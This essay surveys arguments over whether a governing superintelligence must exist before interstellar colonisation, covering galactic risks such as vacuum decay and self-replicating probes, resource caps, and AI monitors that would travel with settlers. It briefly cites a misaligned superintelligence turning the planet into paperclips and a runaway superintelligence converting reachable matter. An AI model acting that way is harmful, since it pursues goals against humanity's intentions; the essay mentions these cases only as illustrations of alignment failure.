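# Whether safe interstellar colonisation requires a superintelligence first

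## The question and the terms it uses

Interstellar colonisation means that people or machines found lasting settlements around stars other than the Sun, and that some of those settlements found others. Its advocates usually recommend it as insurance against extinction, because a species spread over many stars can survive the loss of one planet. That reasoning works for a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, whose damage stays where it happens, but not for a disaster that spreads from star to star. A self-replicating machine that hunts for inhabited planets could eventually reach every settlement, and so could a physical reaction that spreads outwards at the speed of light. Extra settlements may well increase the risk from such hazards, because each one is another place where somebody could set the disaster off.

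Some writers conclude that humanity should have a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, before it launches the first mission that could spread from star to star by itself. They think only such a system could foresee and prevent a disaster. Nobody has built either the starship or the superintelligence, so the dispute can draw on little experience and depends heavily on exact definitions and a few very large numbers.

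### Distances and times

The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.2 light-years away, where a light-year is the distance light travels in a year. Our galaxy, the Milky Way, is roughly 100,000 light-years across and contains between 100 and 400 billion stars. No known physical process can carry a message faster than light. Settlers at Proxima who radioed Earth for advice would therefore wait about eight and a half years for an answer, while those on the far rim of the galaxy would wait about 150,000 years, roughly thirty times as long as writing has existed.

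Ships would be slower than messages. At a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft has flown, the trip to Proxima takes 42 years. Even so, probes could spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of the Sun's age of 4.6 billion years. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) gives a minimum of 650,000 years at a tenth of light speed, which leaves almost no time for stops, since a probe would travel 65,000 light-years in that time. It also reports an upper limit of 2 million years from the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who allowed for a pause at each star.

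### Risks, probes and minds

An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of a civilisation's potential. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone is a clear example, but a tyranny that never ended would also count. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) discussed the dangers of nanotechnology and machine intelligence alongside the familiar danger of nuclear holocaust.

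A local risk can destroy one settlement but leaves the others able to restore it. The same event can change class as a civilisation grows. An asteroid strike big enough to end humanity while it lives on one planet becomes only a local risk once people elsewhere can come back and rebuild.

A galactic existential risk could end the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size, because the disaster spreads by itself or has unlimited range. The standard example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. The term comes from Jordan Stone, who was a doctoral student when he wrote *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). Stone classes a quasar as a localised risk, although it might sterilise large regions of the inner galaxy, because a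 civilisation could survive one by settling far enough away.

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. It might land on an asteroid, mine the metal, build two more probes and send each to an unvisited star. If every copy did the same, the thirty-seventh generation would number more than 130 billion, about one for each star in the galaxy on the lower estimate. Many authors call these machines von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-replication. As Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* points out, he never applied the idea to space.

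A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. A system that outdid the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at negotiation, and so on through the professions would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't, because it can only play chess. The definition covers ability, not power, so a superintelligence might do nothing except answer questions. Most of the dispute is about a governing superintelligence, one with the power to watch settlements and stop dangerous acts.

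Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. A singleton need not be superintelligent. A world government that no rebel or rival could ever defeat would be one, even if every official in it were human.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers, or humanity, intend it to pursue. Writers usually illustrate the absence of alignment with the story of a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns the entire planet into them. The definition leaves open whether the makers' intentions or humanity's should count, which matters because a system could serve its makers faithfully and be a calamity for everybody else.

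### From a list of disasters to a hypothesis

The worry predates the present debate. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) recounts how the physicist Frank Tipler used von Neumann's work to argue that if any earlier civilisation had released self-reproducing probes, they should be everywhere by now. Nobody sees them, and Tipler took their absence as evidence that there are no such civilisations. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that intelligent species would refuse to build such probes, because probes that kept copying themselves would consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials and building them would be suicidal.

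The exchange behind today's argument took place over nine days in April 2015. On 10 April the journalist George Dvorsky published *12 Ways Humanity Could Destroy The Entire Solar System* on the site io9. The article opens with a warning of "wild speculation ahead", and most of its entries are large-scale engineering accidents, such as a botched attempt to turn Jupiter into a star. Three entries describe things that can spread. Self-replicating probes might mutate, return and tear up the Solar System. Swarms of tiny replicating robots, the "grey goo" of older speculation, might be carried off their planet. A runaway superintelligence might convert whatever matter it could reach into something it valued.

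Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher whom Dvorsky had consulted for the list, replied in *The end of the worlds* (2015) with a narrower question: which threats reach far enough to endanger a civilisation of many planets or many stars? He was thinking of the Fermi question of why we see no sign of other civilisations. If disasters are the reason, they have to strike reliably, and a civilisation with several self-sufficient habitats is largely immune to anything that wrecks one planet.

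Sandberg's way of sorting the threats starts with geometry. If an accident releases energy *E* in all directions, that energy is spread over a sphere of area 4π*r*² at distance *r*. A habitat that can survive a dose *e* per unit area is therefore safe beyond *r* = √(*E*/4π*e*). Doubling the deadly range takes four times the energy, and Sandberg estimates that an accident has to approach a supernova before it sterilises the space between stars. He adds that focusing the energy into a beam lengthens the range but shrinks the volume affected. The claim about volume looks like a mistake. The volume of a cone grows with the cube of its length, so a beam that covers a hundredth of the sky reaches ten times as far and affects ten times the volume. This doesn't undermine his argument, which only requires the range to be finite.

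Effects that sustain themselves escape this limit if they can cross empty space. Vacuum decay and replicating machines can, but a black hole can't, because it swallows its planet, gives off a harmful burst of energy and stops. Sandberg thinks a replicator is unlikely to become spaceworthy by accident unless it begins among machinery that already moves through space, and he worries more about deliberate design. He concludes that whatever is most likely to destroy an interplanetary civilisation would replicate or sustain itself, spread through space, and tend to follow those who flee.

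The science-fiction writer Charlie Stross then proposed a threat that fits this description. He called its makers griefers, a gamers' word for players who enjoy ruining the game for others. Ryan Cooper describes the method in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*. The makers need to launch only one probe, because it copies itself. It is programmed to look for solar systems with plenty of planetary mass, where it takes the planets apart and makes them into a swarm of solar-powered computers that catch all the star's light. The swarm searches nearby systems for signs of life, such as oxygen in an atmosphere or artificial radio signals. When it finds some, it fires an array of lasers powered by the star's whole output. The lasers have a range of hundreds of light-years and can destroy an Earth-sized planet in under an hour.

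Stross also objected to the reassuring part of Sandberg's argument, that distant habitats can serve as backups. A habitat can do so only if it can survive without supplies from home, and Stross doubted that any population smaller than several million could maintain both its machinery and its culture. An outpost that depends on shipped rations, like a base in Antarctica, is much cheaper to build but fails when the shipments stop. A civilisation might therefore have hundreds of outposts and still not survive the loss of its home.

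The economist Robin Hanson (2015) closed the exchange on 19 April with *Beware general visible prey*. He found the griefers unconvincing as an explanation of the silent sky. He argued that some of them would sooner or later try to settle a large volume instead of sterilising it, and that once one such attempt had succeeded well enough, the rest could hardly stop it. This is a fair objection to griefers as an answer to the Fermi question, but their victims would die whether or not the killers then settled. Hanson thought none of the chances low enough to justify complacency. His own fear was of a disaster before starflight, in which our descendants, still confined to the Solar System, can see and reach everything worth taking and prey on one another until nothing is left.

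Sandberg, Stross and Hanson were mainly trying to explain why nobody else seems to be out there. Ten years later, on 18 June 2025, Stone used the same material to argue that if such disasters are possible, a galaxy full of independent settlements will almost certainly produce one in time, so they should be prevented before the settlers leave. Stone posted the essay on two discussion sites. On LessWrong, Stone wrote that a governance system able to prevent these disasters "needs to be in place" before colonisation begins, but on the Effective Altruism Forum only that it "may need to be in place". Neither sentence mentions a superintelligence, which the essay presents as one potential way of providing the governance.

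The idea was later named the "vulnerable universe hypothesis". In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, published on 19 February, Stone (2026) credits the phrase to a post by the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. It echoes the title of Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and extends that paper's idea from one planet to all of them. Bostrom calls a world vulnerable, roughly, if there is some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default. One of his examples is a do-it-yourself biology kit that would let almost anyone with basic training kill millions.

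### What "precondition" can mean

Calling a superintelligence a precondition of safe settlement could mean that it is necessary, that it is sufficient, or that it is sensible to have one first even if it is neither. It is easy to attack one of these claims and think one has refuted another. Air travel illustrates the differences. A pilot is, for now, necessary for a safe passenger flight but not sufficient, because engines can fail. Checking the weather forecast before take-off is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it is still sensible, even though plenty of flights would land safely without it.

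The claim that a superintelligence is necessary means that no settlement of the stars can be safe without one. A single workable alternative would refute it, such as a treaty, a ship design or a much less capable machine. Stone's sentence about governance has this form, at least as it appears on LessWrong, but it supports a conclusion about superintelligence only if nothing less could do the governing. Without that premise, the conclusion is much weaker. *Destroying the universe: How hard can it be?*, an essay on vacuum decay, argues that if anyone can trigger the decay deliberately, then a fully laissez-faire approach to space is inadvisable. This supports having rules but leaves open who or what should enforce them.

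Calling a superintelligence sufficient means that settlement would be safe once it existed. A single hazard that it could not stop would refute this claim. Stone argues against the claim because Stone expects destruction to beat defence at the limits of technology, so a hostile superintelligence built elsewhere in the galaxy would probably remain an existential risk even if a well-aligned one already existed.

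The remaining claim is that a superintelligence should come first because it would help. It would know more physics than anyone alive, and might find out which of the hazards are real. Stone's second essay makes a similar claim. Stone expects any plan made today to be very bad, and thinks a superintelligence would replace it if humanity solves alignment. The relevant objections are about what humanity loses by waiting and what it risks by building the system at all. Showing that another safeguard would work, or that a hazard is unstoppable, doesn't refute the claim.

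There are five main positions. Stone holds that some form of government able to prevent galactic disasters should exist before the first self-spreading mission, and that a network of aligned superintelligences is one candidate. Those who favour simpler safeguards expect that settlers could take law enforcement with them, for example as limited AI monitors on every ship, or could live under a cap on the energy and matter that any one settlement may own. Sceptics about the hazards doubt that physics permits anything that could wipe out life across a whole galaxy, or expect defenders to have the advantage. Opponents of a governing superintelligence think a machine with power over every settlement would be more dangerous than the threats it guarded against. Others think the order of events will settle the question, because they expect superintelligence to arrive long before anyone can build a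 starship.

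## The argument that a superintelligence must come first

Stone doesn't number the steps of the case in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, but it rests on five premises:

1. Galactic existential risks are possible. Physics permits at least one of them, and somebody with advanced enough technology could set it off.
2. Once many independent settlements exist, one of them will almost certainly set off such a disaster in the end.
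3. Only a government that travels with the settlers, or ahead of them, can prevent this.
4. That government must know every route to such a disaster, see anyone who starts down one, and have the power to stop them.
5. Nothing short of a superintelligence could do all that.

Anyone who accepts all five premises must also accept that a superintelligence should exist before the first self-spreading mission leaves. The timing follows from the premise that the government must travel with the settlers. If the government could set out later and catch up with them, colonisation could start without it. Stone thinks faster ships could probably overtake an early mission, though its passengers might refuse to let an AI govern them.

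Stone's argument doesn't require the settlers to be reckless or cruel. Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galaxy is a wish to end astronomical suffering, meaning suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. But the motive hardly matters to the argument. Stone argues that even if each settlement is very unlikely to destroy the galaxy, one almost certainly will, given enough settlements and enough time.

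### The six conditions

Stone lists six conditions that the governing system would have to meet. One is that it spreads through space ahead of human civilisation, or at least alongside it. A treaty that everyone signed on Earth wouldn't satisfy this, because the signatories' descendants would live light-years away with nobody to enforce it. Every ship would need to carry the government. The government would also need ships as fast as anyone else's, or a group that disliked it could outrun it.

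The system also has to be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or evade. No state has come close to this. People still escape from prisons, which are probably the most closely watched places on Earth, and the settlers would have billions of years to look for a weakness.

The superintelligence must know every possible route to a galactic existential risk or to astronomical suffering. If some arrangement of particle beams could trigger vacuum decay, it would have to know this before any settlement tried it. It must also be able to observe every activity relevant to those routes. An accelerator as wide as a planet's orbit would be easy to spot, but the design for a self-replicating weapon could be stored on a single computer, so the system would have to monitor private computers as well as building sites.

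The system needs enough power nearby to stop anyone it catches, since help from even the nearest star would probably take decades to arrive. Finally, it must recognise alien civilisations as they emerge and either integrate itself into them or work with them, so it might police beings who had no part in setting it up.

Stone remarks that the demands for knowledge, observation and power "basically describe God", and concludes that it might be necessary to create a God-like being, "or at least a superintelligence", before colonisation. Stone also suggests a back door that would let a galactic disaster go ahead if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering, reasoning that some fates are worse than extinction. It's hard to see how a system with this back door could be impossible to manipulate, since anyone who could cause the suffering, or fake the evidence of it, could use the back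 door to let the disaster happen.

### Why a fixed list of dangers wouldn't do

Stone stresses that the system has to adapt, since nobody can list every hazard of the next few billion years when the ships leave. Asking people today for a complete list might be like asking an ancient Roman how artificial intelligence could bring down twenty-first-century civilisation. Stone guesses that the essay's list covers less than half of the galactic existential risks.

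To get some idea of how many threats remain undiscovered, Stone listed 100 threats from space that could destroy Earth and counted the discoveries in each decade. The count seems to have passed its peak. This is weak evidence, because threats to Earth are only a stand-in for threats to a galaxy. Stone also notes that the dip might be temporary and that the count could climb quickly if AI speeds up research.

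In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives better reasons to expect surprises. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy said he spoke as an expert in explosives, which he was, but his expertise was in a different kind of explosive.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and use the oxygen. The inhabitants would be safe only until they understood this chemistry, because anyone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could light the sand, and the fire would consume everything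 in its path.

Nielsen concludes that such dangers depend on chance local conditions as well as the laws of physics. Chemists on Earth know that magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, but a ship's crew could know this too and still not realise they were about to land on magnesium sand.

So Stone is right that a rule book written at departure would fall behind. That alone doesn't show that a superintelligence is needed, since ordinary institutions adapt too. Governments regularly ban newly invented drugs, but usually after somebody has made and sold them. A galactic disaster allows no second attempt, so the governing system would have to find each danger before any settlement did. If some settlements had superintelligences, human regulators would probably be too slow. This seems a better argument that only a superintelligence could govern than Stone's appeal to how hard the future is to foresee.

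### The same argument on one planet

Bostrom had already made a similar case about Earth. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example of a black ball, he supposes that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In reality a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

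The world could avoid the devastation that Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis predicts by first leaving what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, and nothing reliably solves global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade, a threshold well below extinction. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false.

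Bostrom considers four possible remedies. Stopping technological development would be unrealistic and ruinous, although holding back especially dangerous lines of research can buy time. Changing people's motives would help less than one might hope. This can be illustrated by a new weapon that would devastate civilisation only if the number of people willing to use it exceeded some threshold. Assume the threshold is equally likely to fall within each power of ten in a range spanning three to six of them. Halving the number of willing people lowers that number by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth to a twentieth of the range. This fits Bostrom's estimate that the risk might fall by 5 or 10 per cent. One culprit is enough to cause a galactic disaster, so in a population large enough to contain many, halving their number would hardly reduce the risk.

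That leaves policing and government. Bostrom concludes that a general defence needs preventive policing that can intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons to refuse. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag" that everyone wears round the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously send recordings to computers for interpretation. He also says that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the invention, much as Stone wants a government in place before the first starship.

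But Bostrom's argument doesn't imply that a superintelligence is needed. He thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly protect itself against a considerable share of the dangers from individuals and small groups. He deliberately leaves out almost all the drawbacks of such protection because he considers them well known, so his paper can't settle whether it would be worth having.

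*Superintelligence and the future of governance* (Torres, 2019) connects the problem of policing to superintelligence. Technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented destructive power. Some scholars suggest that states should respond by becoming a little "less liberal" and conducting mass surveillance of their citizens. Torres objects that the same technologies weaken the state's ability to enforce its laws, so citizens would give up their privacy to a state that could no longer protect them. Torres sees only one plausible escape, at least from where we stand now: a "supersingleton", a singleton run by a friendly superintelligence, under a new social contract. This is a further reason to work on the control problem, the problem of ensuring that an AI more capable than humans benefits them.

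Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was more sceptical. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to cases like the easy bomb, and he warned of the downsides of relying too heavily on government. If he is right about the trend, Torres's case is much less urgent. Stone's case is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on destruction becoming easier. A disaster that only the richest settlement in the galaxy could cause would still reach all the others.

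### Would a superintelligence meet the conditions?

Torres and Stone both argue by elimination that safe interstellar colonisation requires a superintelligence, because people and their institutions couldn't make it safe. This assumes that a superintelligence could.

Read literally, Stone's conditions require a system that knows all routes to disaster, observes any relevant activity and is impossible to avoid. A superintelligence far exceeds the best human minds, but exceeding them is far from knowing everything, so it wouldn't qualify either. Stone also argues that a settlement with a tiny constant chance of causing a disaster will eventually cause one. The same reasoning implies that a governor with a tiny constant chance of missing a disaster will eventually miss one.

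The conditions make more sense as ideals that a good system would come close to. Suppose a fatal disaster would occur about once every million years in an ungoverned galaxy. A governor that stopped 99 per cent of these disasters would extend the expected wait to 100 million years, and one that stopped 99.9999 per cent would extend it to a trillion years, about 70 times the present age of the universe. A civilisation might well accept that risk. But then how intelligent the governor must be depends on how much risk is acceptable, and a machine well short of superintelligence might be enough.

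A system can also block a route to disaster without knowing what it is. Museum staff can ban naked flames without listing every way a visitor might start a fire. Similarly, a limit on how much energy anyone may concentrate in one place would rule out every disaster that needs more, including those nobody has thought of. It would not stop a danger that needs little energy to start, such as a self-replicating machine.

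Stone calls the foresight that the conditions require "inconceivable" without a superintelligence. Even if that's true, a superintelligence might not have the foresight either. A horse is much faster than a person, but neither can run a mile in a minute.

Greater intelligence helps more with some kinds of ignorance than with others. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, a forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately can predict only about twenty days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Other facts, such as what lies on a planet nobody has looked at, can only be learned by observation. Stone also wants the governor to anticipate what any of hundreds of millions of star systems might do over billions of years. The best reason for wanting a superintelligent governor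 is that those systems might have superintelligences of their own, but even a superintelligent governor might not be enough then, because it would have to predict minds as capable as itself.

### An adviser instead of a governor

An adviser would have a much smaller task than a governor. It would only have to find out, before anyone left, which of the hazards are real. For example, it could report whether vacuum decay is possible and what it would take to cause it, and leave the decisions to people.

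The case for waiting for an adviser rests on much weaker assumptions, since it doesn't require disaster to be nearly certain or the machine's knowledge to be complete. Let *p* be the probability that the hazards are real, and assume that if they are, an uninformed launch would eventually destroy humanity's whole future. Let *q* be the share of that loss that good advice would avert, and *c* the share of the future's value that waiting would lose. Waiting is then worthwhile if *p* × *q* is greater than *c*. In February 2026 Stone put the chance that the hazards are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day. If *p* is 20 per cent and advice would avert only half the loss, humanity should wait unless waiting would lose more than a tenth of the future's value. This calculation leaves out the danger of building a superintelligence, which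 could outweigh everything else in it.

An adviser might not be able to find out some things. Stone suspects that even a superintelligence might never prove that there is no contagious idea able to topple any civilisation it reached. Stone also wonders whether some important properties of the universe can only be discovered from data gathered all over it. Nielsen's magnesium planet raises a similar difficulty. An adviser on Earth could say more about the laws of physics than about distant places, so settlers would probably need fresh advice when they arrived.

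The research might also create the danger it was meant to assess. Nielsen calls simple, easily executed instructions for immense destruction "recipes for ruin". He admits that scientists, himself included, find it very tempting to prove that such recipes exist, but he thinks they should resist. He tells how the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor described the ingredients of a crude bomb to the writer John McPhee but held back details he thought too dangerous to share. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and then worked out the design, but the plutonium was still very hard to get.

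In Bostrom's story of the easy bomb, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, faces a related problem. He wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. A superintelligent adviser that discovered how to trigger vacuum decay would be in much the same position. It could announce a limit, such as a maximum energy for particle accelerators, without explaining why. But people who disliked the limit would demand reasons, and they could infer from the limit itself roughly where to look.

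If the adviser found that none of the hazards was real, a governor would have no galactic disasters to prevent. If it found a real one, somebody would still have to guard against it, and the adviser could estimate how much policing that would take. Humanity could therefore wait for the adviser's findings before deciding whether to hand over power.

### Stone's second thoughts

Stone, who had doubts about the governor from the start, concedes that it has "very authoritarian vibes" and proposes pairing it with a long reflection. During this period humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, would work out its values before taking irreversible steps. The reflection might settle the worries about freedom, or it might produce an alternative. People could give up colonising the galaxy and expand only in digital worlds, using the physical universe for raw materials. Or they could become so wise that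 none of their descendants would ever start a disaster. If such wisdom is possible, the premise that only a superintelligence can make colonisation safe is false.

By February 2026 Stone had grown more doubtful. Stone expected an aligned superintelligence to replace any plan made now, and admitted that the plan in the first essay hadn't been very good. Nobody knows whether the hazards are real, how much energy each would take, or whether there are aliens. Stone had earlier thought that attack would beat defence between the stars, but now thought that fundamental physics favours the defender. Stone also wrote that an enforcer able to eliminate any settlement that grew too large would be in deep tension with free will. Stone discussed several plans but declined to name a favourite, to avoid helping to lock one in.

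In these remarks the superintelligence is mainly a planner. Stone recommends working on alignment now so that an aligned system can later help decide what to do about the galaxy. That system's plan might not include a governing superintelligence.

Planning can be left to a future superintelligence only for problems that won't arise before it exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the general point that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the coming challenges but that others will arrive before it does. An early starship would be one of those. In 2025, Stone similarly argued against leaving the whole matter to AI, because a mission might be ready before an aligned superintelligence is, and humanity may therefore have to prevent launches in the meantime. People would have to agree on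 such a ban and enforce it without a superintelligence's help.

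## The case that simpler safeguards would be enough

If people without a superintelligence could stop every early starship from leaving, perhaps they could also regulate the settlements that later starships founded. Those who favour simpler safeguards mostly accept that a lawless galaxy would be dangerous, but they think a few rules, and machines that only enforce those rules, could make it safe.

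In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone argues that disaster becomes inevitable when settlements are powerful, divergent and abundant. Powerful settlements can set off a galactic disaster, deliberately or by accident. Divergent settlements act independently, and their values can drift apart. Abundant settlements occupy many places in space. The threat diminishes if any of these conditions no longer holds.

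Removing settlements' power to cause a galactic disaster would eliminate the risk that they cause one, if anyone can manage it. Removing abundance would still leave at least one powerful civilisation, which could make a fatal mistake. Stone notes that if every settlement ran the same programme, the chance of disaster would be very close to either 0 or 1, because they would all do roughly the same thing.

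Stone also considers letting the hazards arise and defending against them. A debris field around a star system could destroy probes arriving at nearly the speed of light, since hitting a gram of rock at nine-tenths of that speed releases more energy than the Hiroshima bomb. Groups of settlements could also cut off all contact with one another to stop a contagious idea from spreading between them. But nobody knows of a defence against vacuum decay, and defences against undiscovered hazards are hard to design. The other proposals therefore try to stop anyone from starting a disaster.

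### Capping what a settlement may own

A resource cap would limit the energy or matter that any one settlement may own. Scientists would work out the smallest amount needed to set off a galactic disaster, and the law would keep every settlement below it. The limit might be one star system or a million. Stone supposes that triggering vacuum decay would take at least a star's worth of energy. According to *Destroying the universe*, it looks very unlikely that anyone could trigger it in the near term with the Solar System's resources.

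In one version of the plan, only an enforcer has legal access to more resources than the cap allows, so it can overpower any settlement that breaks the law. It could put its resources to good use when it had nothing to enforce, and a council might oversee it. Stone admits it's hard to say how the enforcer should distribute its forces. Suppose strength depends only on resources and every settlement owns the maximum. To win quickly everywhere, the enforcer would need a garrison at each star stronger than the settlement there, so it would own more than half of everything. It could manage with far less if it kept its forces in one place, but distant settlements would then have years or millennia before it reached them.

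If the cap sat just below the dangerous amount, each garrison, being stronger than its settlement, would own enough to set off the disaster it was there to prevent. A lower cap would solve this. If the cap were a tenth of the dangerous amount, a garrison twice as strong as its settlement would own only a fifth of that amount. However, the settlers would have to live on a tenth of what they could safely have used.

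Stone's other version replaces the enforcer with neighbouring settlements, which would join forces against any settlement that exceeded the cap, partly because none of them wants a neighbour that can dominate the rest. States have often behaved like this, but slowly. The European powers formed seven coalitions before they defeated revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and a galactic disaster might leave no time for a second coalition. A few settlements might also decide that the cap was foolish and combine their resources to defy it. Stone expects this to happen often among billions of settlements.

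Even a perfectly enforced energy cap wouldn't stop hazards that need little energy, so Stone has to assume that these either don't exist or pose no threat. Nielsen gives a reason to worry about that assumption. He calculates that a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost around $50,000 as electricity. A hundred American homes use roughly that much electricity in a year, so a cap high enough to power a small town would not have prevented the atomic bomb.

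The concentration of the energy also matters. A proton collision in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, has about as much energy as a dozen flying mosquitoes, but in a space far smaller than an atom. If vacuum decay depends more on concentration than on total energy, a clever design might cause it with much less energy than the first calculations suggested, and the cap would be too high.

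A reader of Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested a cautious way to find the right level. Before anyone left the Solar System, humanity would increase each person's resources tenfold, study what went wrong, and repeat. The reader counted about seven more steps before everyone had their share of a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that catches all the Sun's light. Measured by energy, it would take about thirteen steps from today, since people now use a little over 2 kilowatts each and an equal share of the Sun's output is nearly 50 trillion kilowatts. More steps would give more chances to learn how people evade a limit. But the trial couldn't safely reveal the dangerous amount, because the first person to exceed it might destroy everything.

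### Monitors that travel with the settlers

A commenter posting as Buck on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thought people would probably just find some way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers to "force them not to do stuff". Law enforcement would then be present at every settled star from the start, though Buck left the details open.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives a much fuller design, although its monitor is a superintelligence. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts and protects people and property. Every probe that left the Solar System would carry a nightwatchman, except that very slow probes and those that couldn't replicate themselves could safely travel without one. On arrival, the nightwatchman would enforce a short code that forbids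 settlers to violate property rights, destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. It would let no probe leave the new settlement without a copy of itself, so enforcement would spread as far as the settlers did.

The nightwatchman would have to remain stronger than anyone else in the settlement. To do so, it would watch the growth of industry and check how people used their computers. According to Forethought, it might have to monitor every large industrial facility, though perhaps not every individual. The settlers would govern themselves in other matters. This would restrict their freedom much less than a government that ran their lives, but they could never vote the nightwatchman out.

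Jacob Watts, another commenter on Stone's first essay, suggested something weaker, a network of detectors spread throughout a settlement. They would look only for signs of a galactic weapon and instantly delete everything else they recorded. They would have little power beyond raising an alarm, and people would decide how to respond. A poor farming world would need hardly any monitoring, while a research company working on dangerous technology would need a lot. Local police would run the detectors, and a settlement that couldn't prove it had installed them might be invaded.

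Instant deletion protects privacy, but it makes new hazards harder to deal with. If physicists discovered in the year 5000 that some common industrial process was the first step towards a weapon, nobody could search old records to see who had already used it. The detectors could only flag its use from then on.

Stone first replied that somebody might trigger vacuum decay before an alarm could bring help, and doubted that the scheme would work unless messages could travel between stars almost instantly. By 2026 Stone was more favourable, on the grounds that very sophisticated detectors might draw attention to a project long before anyone started building the equipment. This seems the better view, because the police would have the whole period of preparation in which to act, even if setting off the device takes only a moment.

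Nielsen has proposed research into "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that would detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He uses "provable" loosely to mean very strongly guaranteed, with mathematical proof where it applies. He is hopeful partly because existing surveillance systems have mostly developed with little outside oversight, so engineers have hardly explored the alternatives. He also suggests that such surveillance could come first and make superintelligence safe, the reverse of the order Stone proposed. But he offers no design, and he is writing about one planet, where police can fly anywhere within a day.

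### A forbidden device

A hypothetical example shows how these safeguards would work together. Suppose physicists have found that a machine could trigger vacuum decay by releasing a year's worth of the Sun's energy output at a single point. The law therefore allows each settlement to collect only a thousandth of its star's light. A settlement around a Sun-like star decides to build the machine anyway.

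A settlement could get enough energy for the machine without breaking that law by saving everything it collected for a thousand years. The cap must therefore also limit how much energy a settlement may store, say to a thousandth of what the machine needs. A larger store would be hard to hide. Even as antimatter, the most compact fuel known, the full amount would weigh about 67 trillion tonnes, as much as an asteroid some 40 kilometres across.

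A travelling monitor would detect the store growing past the limit and order the settlers to stop. If they refused, it would shut down the collectors. It could do this without identifying the machine's purpose, so the settlers would gain nothing by claiming the machine was a telescope.

With detectors alone, whether police could stop a violation would depend on how far away they were and how fast they could travel. Suppose settlers ignore the cap and start building collectors all round their star, which will take 50 years. The detectors notice after 3 years, and the nearest police are 10 light-years away, so the alarm reaches them in year 13. Ships travelling at half the speed of light would arrive in year 33, in time to stop the work, but ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would not arrive until year 113, long after it was finished.

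A thousand settlements might instead pool their resources, each contributing only the energy it may legally own. Stone would have the enforcer oversee their communications and draw borders around their resources. Applying the cap to places instead of owners might be enough. The monitor in the star system where the settlements were building would count all the energy there, whoever owned it, and turn away deliveries that exceeded the limit. The settlements could then move the project to the space between the stars, where there is no monitor. To prevent this, monitors would also have to stop large exports of energy, including laser beams, which would restrict a good deal of honest trade.

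None of these limits would catch the same settlement if it designed a self-replicating weapon, because the first copy might weigh less than a car and use less energy than a factory. To stop it, the monitor would have to recognise the weapon from its design.

### Making settlements agree

Stone thinks divergence is probably the easiest of the three features to remove. The mildest way to reduce it is a common constitution. In a comment on Stone's first essay, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he had long felt humanity would want to bind all its settlements to such a constitution. It would forbid settlements from committing hostile acts against each other, preparing advanced weapons for such acts, or improperly seizing territory. Settlers could otherwise live as they liked.

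Ord's comment doesn't explain who would enforce the constitution, and an unenforced promise is weak even on one planet. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Ord also saw that a constitution against aggression would not cover accidents. A settlement could obey every article and still run a fatal experiment. A further article might ban such experiments, but only the ones its drafters knew about. The constitution is best understood as the set of rules that monitors would enforce.

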